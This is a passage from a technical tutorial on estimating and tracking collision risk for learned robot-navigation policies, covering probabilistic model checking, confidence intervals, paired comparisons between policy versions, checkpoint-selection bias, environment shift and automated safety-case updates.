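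The researchers assessed the docking policy on 500 starts, using data from a real water tank. The method gave a more pessimistic result than ordinary simulation from the same starts, as expected, because it counts every possible collision as a real one. With the original POLAR, almost all starts appeared unsafe. Even with the improved version of POLAR, the policy's reliability was low. The researchers attribute this to training that rewarded fast docking but did not account for safety.

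An assessment based on 500 sampled starts still has sampling error, because the proofs only remove uncertainty about what happens from the starts the engineer sampled. If 50 of them could not be verified, the 95% interval for the share of all starts that can't be verified would be about 7.5% to 13%.

The researchers ran the real vehicle only from starting states already verified as safe, to avoid crashing it. The real docking runs therefore show that the method works with the hardware, but they can't confirm the failure rate.

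Local proofs can also cover states that the policy never met in training. The wheeled robot's four exits from the explored region raise the upper figure for its collision frequency from 6% to 10%. Proving that three of those exits would not have led to a collision would lower this figure to 7%. The proof requires a correct model of the robot's motion in the unexplored region, where there is the least data to support one.

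### A computed guarantee and 10,000 simulations

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, used a model checker before training rather than after. Their simulated car must turn left at a junction without traffic lights, past another car, a pedestrian or both. For each state and action, the checker computes the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision. During and after training, the car may choose only actions for which this probability exceeds 0.9999. If no action qualifies, it follows the safest available policy.

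The researchers then simulated each policy 10,000 times:

| Traffic | Collisions, ordinary training | Collisions, restricted actions | Average steps, ordinary and restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.63% | 0 | 22.7 and 17.2 |
| Car | 0.20% | 0 | 14.8 and 22.4 |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.96% | 0 | 22.2 and 28.5 |

The zero-failure bound puts the risk below 0.03% with 95% confidence after 10,000 runs without a collision. Confirming the 0.01% stated in the guarantee at the same confidence would take about 30,000 collision-free runs. A car with a true risk of 0.02% would still have a 14% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a collision. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions, but believe their requirement is strict enough to prevent them in this environment.

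The guarantee applies to each action separately, so the risk can add up over a turn. An action passes the check if the risk would stay below 0.01% provided the car drove as safely as possible from then on. But in the next step, the car may choose any action that passes, and so take a further risk of almost 0.01%. Over the 28 steps of an average turn with both a car and a pedestrian, the total could approach 0.3%.

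A risk of 0.3% would have produced about 30 collisions in the 10,000 simulated runs, and there were none. The simulations also provide a check on the grid, because the simulated car moved continuously while the checker used positions 2 meters apart and interpolated between them.

For the case with both another car and a pedestrian, the researchers did not check the full model, which would have about 23 million states (204 for the car, times 793 for the other car, times 145 for the pedestrian). Instead, they allowed only actions that passed both simpler checks, which ignores how the other car and the pedestrian react to each other. The evidence for this case therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

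### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on the environment model the engineer has and how large it is.

| Situation | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete model, up to tens of thousands of states | Query the policy in each state, then check the chain | Collision probability in the model |
| Discrete model, too large to build | Deep statistical model checking | Estimate with a confidence interval |
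| Continuous motion with known equations, few variables, short horizon | MOSAIC or interval MDPs | Upper bound for every start |
| Known motion, limited sensor error, many different starts | Local proofs weighted by use | Conservative failure rate |
| Simulator or robot without a usable model | Count episodes | Estimate with a confidence interval |

For most mobile robots, the last row is the realistic option. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck for proofs over several steps, and note that there are still no standard benchmarks for comparing them. They also list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem, and an assessor of a nearly finished robot cares about these failures.

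These methods can still help test a larger system. If they can put an upper bound on the risk for episodes that start from ordinary states in open space, the engineer can use the available episodes to test situations involving doorways and people.

### When the environment model is wrong

All the calculations in this section assume that the environment model is correct. For example, the proof that the bouncing ball never stops holds for a ball that loses 10% of its energy when it hits the ground. If a softer floor absorbed more, the bound of 0.0 would no longer apply, but the calculation would still return it.

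Suppose the wheeled robot has to brake ten times per episode, and one wheel slip in ten causes a collision. If the slip probability in the model is 0.1% per braking, the computed collision probability is about 0.1% per episode. If the real floor is smoother and the wheels slip 1% of the time, the true collision probability is about 1%. The model checker's result is then about ten times too low, even if it is computed to six decimal places.

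The robot would have a 61% chance of completing fifty test episodes without a collision, so collisions would probably not reveal the mistake. But the robot would brake 500 times in those episodes, and the engineer should see about five slips instead of the 0.5 that the model predicts. If the model were right, five or more slips would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 such sets of episodes. Checking the model against frequent observations, such as slips and stopping distances, is therefore much more efficient than waiting for collisions.

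If the engineer is unsure about a probability, entering a range is safer. Storm supports interval MDPs, as Volk and colleagues show in their tutorial. With a slip probability between 0.1% and 2%, the worst-case risk per episode would be about 2%. But as with the intervals on a fitted chain, this worst case leaves out any event missing from the model.

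## Following the probability across policy updates

A safety estimate applies to only one policy version, so each retrained version needs its own. An update meant to prevent collisions at doorways can also change how the robot drives across open floor. Besides a new estimate, the team will want to know whether the update made the robot safer.

Dong and colleagues saw large swings in safety early in training, which they attribute to drastic changes in the network's weights. Later updates usually change less, but a small change in behavior can still affect safety a lot. In the Racetrack example above, braking one cell later made a crash about five times as likely.

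### Comparing two versions

In a fair comparison, only the policy differs. The engineer freezes both versions, including the way each picks its actions, and runs them with the same start distribution, time limit, definition of a collision and simulator release. The result to report is the difference between the two collision rates, with a confidence interval. For rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ from separate sets of $n$ episodes, the normal approximation gives

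$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)+\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the old version collides in 6 of 100 episodes and the new one in 3 of 100. The estimated reduction is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.7 points, so the update may have removed nearly all the collisions or made them more frequent.

To find the number of episodes in advance, the engineer chooses the smallest change worth detecting and the power, which is the probability of detecting a change of that size. With 80% power and a two-sided error probability of 5%, each version needs about

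$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes. A fall from 6% to 3% takes about 750 episodes per version, or a little over four hours of driving for each. With 100 episodes per version, the chance of detecting the same fall is less than one in five. A fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 episodes per version, so the comparison gets harder as the robot gets safer.

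Finding "no significant difference" does not show that an update is harmless. If an update raises the risk from 6% to 7%, a comparison with 750 episodes per version will detect the rise only about 12% of the time. Five updates that each add one percentage point would bring the risk to 11%, and each might pass when compared with the version before it. Comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the increase about 94% of the time. The engineer should therefore keep the last formally approved version and compare every candidate with both it and the candidate's immediate predecessor.

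### Running both versions from the same starts

Some start states are harder than others, and one version may get more of the hard ones by chance. The engineer can remove this source of error by running both versions from the same list of start states. In a simulator, both runs can also use the same random seed, so that they have the same sensor noise and pedestrians.

Suppose the engineer does this for 300 starts:

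| | New version collides | New version does not collide |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version collides** | 7 | 11 |
| **Old version does not collide** | 2 | 280 |

The old version collided 18 times and the new one 9 times. A standard test for two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the versions were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur in about 8% of such comparisons.

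McNemar's test uses only the starts where the outcomes differ. There are 13 here, and the new version did better in 11. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 13 would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would then be 2.2%, so the paired evidence for an improvement is considerably stronger.

Let $b$ be the number of starts from which only the old version collides and $c$ the number from which only the new one does. The estimated reduction in risk is $(b-c)/n$, with an approximate 95% interval of

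$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For the 300 starts, the interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as separate samples would give −0.3 to 6.3 points. If the two policies' outcomes differ in the same proportion of starts generally, about 375 starts would be enough to detect a fall from 6% to 3% with 80% power, instead of the 750 needed with separate samples.

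The paired test has an advantage only if the two versions tend to collide from the same starts. If their collisions were unrelated, about one of the 300 starts would lead to a collision in both versions. Using the same seed helps less if the simulator draws all its random numbers from one stream, because once the new version takes one step more or less than the old one, every later pedestrian may behave differently. Separate streams for sensor noise and for each pedestrian keep the two runs comparable for longer. On a physical robot, the engineer can match the starting position and the layout of the room but not the noise.

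If a team reuses the same 300 starts for every update and keeps retraining until the robot passes on them, it has in effect trained the robot for those starts. The engineer can use the fixed list to compare versions during development and draw new starts for the final estimate.

### A recent comparison: VLX-Go

*VLX-Go* (Lee, Ying and Zhao, 2026) compares two versions of a neural network that steers a simulated robot while it follows a person described in words. The update used DAgger, an imitation method in which the current policy drives while a scripted controller, which has access to everyone's true position, computes the command it would have given at each step. The network then trains on a mixture of these commands and earlier demonstrations. It learns from correct commands instead of rewards, so this is not reinforcement learning, but the statistical comparison is the same.

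Lee and colleagues ran each version once on the same 1,405 episodes per task. They report the collisions for two of the three tasks and for all three together, so the numbers for the single-person task can be calculated from these. We calculated the p-values in the table ourselves, treating the two runs as separate samples.

| Task | Collisions before | Collisions after | Unpaired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
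| Following a person who is alone | 69 | 74 | 0.67 |
| Following a person among others | 170 | 142 | 0.09 |
| Picking out one of several similar people | 132 | 146 | 0.38 |
| All three tasks | 371 | 362 | 0.73 |

With other people around, the collision rate fell from 12.1% to 10.1%. The interval for the reduction runs from −0.3 to 4.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Across all three tasks, there is hardly any evidence of a change. Lee and colleagues conclude that the result supports refinement for the task with distractors but does not show a general improvement.

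A table like the one for the 300 starts could show whether the difference between the two versions is statistically significant. The difference $b-c$ is 28, and for large samples McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 if $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ exceeds 3.84. This requires that at most 204 episodes had different collision outcomes, which means both versions collided in at least 54 of the same episodes. If the collisions were unrelated, we would expect about 17 such episodes. The paper gives each version's total collisions but not this overlap.

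The pairing may also be weak, because Lee and colleagues matched the runs by episode number without checking that the simulator's random states were the same. When they evaluated one model twice, about 23% of the episodes changed outcome. If only the new version collides from a given start, the cause may therefore be chance rather than a fault the update introduced. Running each version several times from every start would help distinguish the two.

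Most of the improvement was in collisions while the robot was moving forward, which fell from 88 to 56 in the task with distractors. Collisions while it was slow, stopped or reversing rose from 82 to 86. Taken alone, the fall in forward collisions would have a p-value of about 0.006. But the paper breaks down the collisions in several ways, so this result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next test than as proof.

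The evaluation software can also change between policy versions. The public test program for this benchmark set up the human figures only for the first episode of each process, so later episodes could show the wrong people. Lee and colleagues corrected this. If a team makes such a correction between two updates, it has to test the old policy again, because the earlier collision count came from a different test.

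### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

A training run produces many checkpoints, and it is tempting to release the one with the fewest collisions. Suppose a team tests 20 checkpoints for 50 episodes each, and all of them have a true risk of 5%. One checkpoint completes its 50 episodes without a collision with probability $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%. The probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

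$$1-(1-0.077)^{20}\approx 80\%.$$

The team would probably find a checkpoint with no recorded collisions, even though it is no safer than the others. That checkpoint would collide an average of 2.5 times in another 50 episodes.

Selection also invalidates the usual confidence statement. If a checkpoint has no collisions in 50 episodes, the upper bound on its risk is 5.8%. But if all 20 checkpoints had a true risk of 6%, there would be a 60% chance that at least one had no collisions, and its bound would be too low. Dividing the 5% error probability by 20 accounts for the selection and raises the bound to 11.3%.

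It is better to use the first 50 episodes only to choose a checkpoint, then test that checkpoint with new starts and seeds. If it completes 300 new episodes without a collision, the upper limit is 1.0%, however many checkpoints the team tried before. The team has to accept the result of the new test, because going back to the second-best checkpoint whenever the first one fails would be selecting again.

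Another option is to choose which checkpoint to test before training begins. Lee and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint of their refinement run, so they did not pick the luckiest one from that run. The last checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one, though, especially if the policy is still changing when training ends.

### Keeping a fixed reference region

Retraining usually adds data, so the explored region grows. The number of exits can then fall even if the robot drives as before. Suppose the wheeled robot left the explored region in 4 of 100 episodes, always into the same corridor. If the team trains for longer in this corridor and redraws the region to include it, the new version might have no exits while entering the corridor just as often.

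The engineer can avoid this confusion by keeping the original region as a fixed reference and reporting exits from both regions:

| | Exits from the reference region | Exits from the updated region |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Version 2 | 9 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The first column shows that version 2 goes to places outside the original region more often. The second shows that training covered most of these places. An engineer who looked only at the updated region would miss the change in the robot's routes, and one who looked only at the reference region would conclude that the robot is in unfamiliar situations more often, when it is in them less often.

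The reference region needs the same state variables, scaling and threshold for every version. If a new version adds a sensor, the engineer can still calculate exits from the reference region using the old variables, but the updated region should include the new ones. The upper figure for a version's collision risk, which counts every exit as a possible collision, should use that version's updated region.

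### Measuring risk while training continues

Dong and colleagues divided their robot's first 300 training episodes into three phases, beginning with the cautious one mentioned earlier. The high reward for first reaching the goal started the optimizing phase, in which the robot explored more and some missions failed. In the optimized phase, the measured properties stabilized, but resilience and detection did not improve because, the researchers say, the training had no objective for them.

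When an update gets a robot in the cautious phase to complete its task, the collision rate may rise even though the robot has become far more useful. The collision rate therefore needs to be reported with the success rate, so that the engineer can compare collisions per completed task as well as per episode.

Small oscillations remained at the end of training, which Dong and colleagues attribute to disturbances in the environment. Sampling could also explain them. With 300 trajectories per measurement, two measurements of an unchanged policy with a 5% crash probability will differ by up to 3.5 percentage points in 95% of cases. A curve of collision rates over training should show an interval at each point so that readers don't mistake this variation for changes in the policy.

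#### Using the measurements to guide training

Deep statistical model checking can be part of training. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) describes a method that pauses training at regular intervals, runs the current policy many times from a representative state in each part of the map, and estimates the probability of reaching the goal. Training then focuses on the parts with poor results, either by starting more episodes there or by reusing experience from there more often.

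An average reward hides rare dangerous situations, and the method is meant to correct for this. A larger penalty for crashing doesn't solve the problem by itself. On the Racetrack map, the policy learned to drive in circles when the penalty was too high.

Evaluation stages originally needed start states that covered the whole map. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, removed this requirement with RARE, a method that saves informative states the robot reaches during training and can restart episodes from them. RARE also estimates each state's regret, the gap between the best result so far in similar states and the current policy's result. A narrow, slippery passage may be dangerous for any policy, so a low success rate there does not necessarily call for more training. A large regret suggests that the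 policy could still improve.

On the main illustrative Racetrack map, RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for standard deep Q-learning. Go-Explore, an earlier method that also restarts from saved states, achieved 0.65. On an easier map, RARE did about as well as the other methods. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, standard deep Q-learning never found the goal. These figures measure only success in reaching the goal, so RARE's remaining 26% may include runs that ended without a crash.

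The reported averages include only training runs in which the policy learned to reach the goal. A team that trains once also risks a failed run, but a failed run is easy to notice and the team can repeat it.

In the main experiments, Gros and colleagues ran the evaluation every 10,000 training episodes. During training, they accepted an error of 0.05 in each estimated probability, with 95% confidence, which requires 738 runs per state under the Okamoto bound. One of the maps had 151 saved states, so each evaluation would need about 111,000 runs, eleven times the number of training episodes between evaluations. More efficient methods need fewer runs, but the computation required explains why this approach is practical mainly in fast simulators.

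The 95% confidence level applies to each state separately. With 151 states, an average of up to about eight estimates could be off by more than 0.05. This does little harm when the estimates are used only to choose where to train next. It matters if an assessor picks the worst state and quotes its estimated probability, because that state may have ranked worst by chance.

#### Bayesian model checking during training

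*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) uses a running safety estimate to decide what training should improve. In each round, the algorithm makes 20 slightly altered copies of the policy and runs one episode with each. It counts the episodes that kept the safety rule and uses that count to update a uniform prior to a Beta posterior. The posterior gives the confidence $c$ that the rule holds with at least the required probability.

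If the required confidence is 98%, the weight on the reward is

$$\lambda=\frac{\max(0,\;c-0.98)}{0.02}.$$

Below 98% confidence, $\lambda$ is zero and the update only tries to reduce violations. At 99%, reward and safety count equally.

In one set of experiments, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle closely without getting too close. The rule allowed up to one or four close approaches per episode, depending on the experiment, and had to hold in at least 85% of episodes. Episodes with some close approaches could therefore count towards the 85%. After 60,000 training episodes, the share of episodes that kept the rule was just above 85%. In another experiment, an agent crossed a small grid with a moving obstacle, and the result was well above the required 90%.

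The running estimate combines episodes from many different policies, so Belzner and Wirsing warn that it needs careful interpretation. Suppose 5% of the first 50,000 training episodes violate the rule, and then a bad update raises the rate to 30% for the next 2,000. The combined rate is 6.0%, so the algorithm would still compute a probability close to 1 that the policy meets a limit of 15%, although the current policy violates the rule twice as often as allowed. Violations from early in training can also make the estimate too pessimistic, as happened in the grid experiment.

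The researchers therefore also froze the policy every 1,000 episodes and tested each frozen policy separately for up to 1,000 more. In the first experiment, confidence from these tests rose during training, but some later policies could still violate the requirement. An assessor should use the results from the frozen policies.

Even these tests do not have the coverage of a fixed-length test, because they stop as soon as the posterior confidence reaches 98%. With a requirement of 85%, a test can stop after 24 episodes if all of them succeed. A policy that keeps the rule in only 84% of episodes has a 1.5% chance of passing at that point, and more chances to pass later.

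Anyone who reimplements the algorithm will also need to check how it counts violations. As printed, it subtracts all successes since the start of training from the 20 episodes in the current round, so the violation count soon becomes negative.

### When old evidence still counts

A team with 400 collision-free episodes from the old version will not want to discard them after a minor update. One way to keep some of their value is to count each old episode as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the new version has completed 50 episodes without a collision. Starting from a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit on its risk depends heavily on the weight:

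| Weight of each old episode | Old evidence is worth | Upper limit for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 episodes | 5.7% |
| 10% | 40 episodes | 3.2% |
| 25% | 100 episodes | 2.0% |
| 100% | 400 episodes | 0.7% |

The best evidence for choosing the weight is the history of earlier updates, since the team cannot determine the right weight from the 50 new episodes. If the team has thoroughly tested several pairs of consecutive versions and each pair had similar collision rates, a substantial weight may be reasonable. If one update doubled the rate, that would be a good reason to use a small weight.

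*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a robot that helps people dress. The method updates the transition probabilities of a Markov chain during use and multiplies the weight of each observation by $1/\alpha$ for every unit of time that passes. The robot can then adapt when a garment starts to snag more often.

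This method suits frequent events better than rare ones. With one observation per unit of time and $\alpha=1.01$, the weighted average is never more precise than an ordinary average of about 200 observations. At a true risk of 0.5%, its standard deviation would be as large as the risk. Gradual discounting also does not fit a policy update, because the update happens at a known moment. It makes more sense to reduce the weight of all earlier episodes once, at the update, and keep later ones at full weight.

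#### If the new version is probably better

Another approach uses the engineer's confidence that the update did not increase the risk. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the two collision probabilities and $x$ the permitted limit. If the new version exceeds the limit, then either the old version exceeded it too, or the new version is riskier than the old one. Therefore

$$P(p_{\text{new}}>x)\;\le\;P(p_{\text{old}}>x)+P(p_{\text{new}}>p_{\text{old}}).$$

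Suppose 2,995 collision-free episodes made us 95% confident that the old version's risk was below 0.1%. If we are 90% confident that the update did not increase the risk, we can be at least 85% confident that the new version's risk is also below 0.1%. We subtract our doubt about the update, here 10%, from the original 95%, and the old episodes cannot reduce that doubt.

A short test of the new version can largely rule out a bad update if such an update would greatly increase the risk. Suppose an update has a 10% probability of being bad, and that a good update leaves the collision risk at 0.05% per episode while a bad one raises it to 5%. After 50 collision-free episodes, the probability that the update was bad falls to about 0.9%. If a bad update would only raise the risk to 0.5%, that probability falls only to about 8%. Fifty episodes are therefore a useful check for serious mistakes, but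 they can't confirm that a very safe robot is still very safe.

#### Updates that add new failures

Training can fix one problem and cause another, so a claim that an update made nothing worse needs evidence. In Lee and colleagues' work, the scripted controller always had the person's position, so it kept giving confident commands when the person was outside the camera's view. Training on all these commands taught the policy to accelerate when no one was in view, and collisions rose sharply. The researchers then filtered out most such commands.

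Engineers often keep every start from which an earlier version collided and run each new version from all of them. This shows whether an old problem has returned, but not whether a new one has appeared elsewhere. It can also make an update look better than it is. Suppose the old version collided from 20 starts, but would collide from each of them only 40% of the time because people move differently in each run. If we ran it once more from each start, we would expect 8 collisions. A new version that collided 8 times would therefore be no improvement, so a fair comparison requires running both versions again from these starts.

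#### Evidence that does not depend on the policy

Retraining changes the action probabilities in a Markov chain, but not how the environment responds to each action. Measurements of the robot's hardware and surroundings, such as wheel slip, stopping distance and how often people step into its path, therefore remain valid, as long as people do not change their behavior in response to the new version.

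To reuse a logged chain in this way, the engineer must have recorded the actions as well as the states. The states must also be detailed enough that each action's transition probabilities stay the same from one version to the next. If "Near" covers everything within one meter of an obstacle, a new version that usually drives 80 centimeters from obstacles will have different transition probabilities from one that drives 30 centimeters away, even if both choose the same action. The log also contains no data on actions that the old version never tried.

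### Separating a policy change from an environment change

The collision rate can change even if the policy stays the same. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. In the paper, a robot follows a planned path, and another robot may appear nearby. A neural network predicts from the other robot's position and motion whether the two will collide, and a controller uses the prediction to decide whether to drive on or wait. The network is a classifier, not a reinforcement-learning policy, but the same problem arises for both.

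At first, the network missed 10 of 210 impending collisions. With its error rates in a Markov chain, PRISM computed a 93.51% probability of completing a movement without a collision. The network then missed 1,200 of 1,300 impending collisions on inputs from a different distribution. The probability fell to 78.78%, although the network and the controller were unchanged.

The second figure may still be too high. Both calculations assume that 25% of encounters would lead to a collision if the robot drove on, but 52% of the cases in the second sample were impending collisions. If that sample reflected normal use, the engineer would have to update the collision probability as well as the network's error rates.

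Fan and Lin also simulated about 150,000 movements for each method. When they drew the inputs evenly from the whole range, the unchanged system was safe in 78.6% of movements, while random guessing was safe in 81.2%. Retraining the network on recent mistakes and recomputing the controller raised the average to 90.5%. In a second experiment, where the inputs drifted over time, the three figures were 82.5%, 84.1% and 91.3%.

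A simple comparison before and after an update mixes the two kinds of change. Suppose version 1 of the wheeled robot collides in 6% of episodes in one building. The team then retrains it, moves it to a second building and again measures 6%. The update seems to have achieved nothing, but testing both versions in both buildings might give:

| | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 6% | 10% |
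| Version 2 | 5% | 6% |

The update reduced the risk by 4 percentage points in the second building, which is harder, but by only 1 point in the first. The team could separate the effect of the update from the effect of the building only because they had tested version 1 in the second building.

If the team can do only one extra test, it should test the old version under the current conditions, because this shows the update's effect where the robot now works. Testing the new version under the old conditions is often impossible on hardware, but in a simulator it only requires that the team archive old environments along with old policy versions. This second test is worth doing if the robot might encounter the old conditions again, since training on new data can make it worse in situations it used to handle well.

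### Updating the safety argument

Each new estimate also affects the documents that use it. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, may cite dozens of test results. If the team updates the policy every week and someone copies the numbers by hand, the safety case will soon contain results from several versions of the policy.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automates part of this work. The software reruns PRISM whenever an engineer saves the query file. It then rebuilds the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the reasoning and evidence behind it. The diagram has one main claim and a separate claim for each query, with PRISM's latest result.

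The researchers demonstrate the software on a robot that inspects a nuclear storage site. The robot slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. The queries include the probability of entering a forbidden zone and the probability of visiting all the waypoints.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far implemented only the design-time part of their framework. They propose that later versions will identify which claims a software update affects, estimate the effort of renewing the evidence, and automatically reopen claims if confidence in them falls below a limit such as 0.95 during use. In *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone*, Ryan, Shahbeigi and colleagues (2024) propose another framework for updating safety evidence, which also uses PRISM.

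The existing software starts when the file of queries changes. Retraining a learned policy changes the policy and the transition probabilities but not the queries, so the team would have to start it for every new policy version.

Many of the queries compute a probability without setting a limit on it. If an update raised the probability of entering a forbidden zone from 1% to 10%, the software would insert the new number, but the query `P=? [ F "forbidden" ]` would not flag the increase as a failure. Writing the query as `P<0.02 [ F "forbidden" ]` would make the check fail.

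For a chain built from test episodes, the limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, not the point estimate. Each result in the safety case also needs the policy version, the list of starts, the simulator release and the number of episodes, so a reviewer can tell whether the probability comes from a new test or the software only recalculated it from the old version's episodes.
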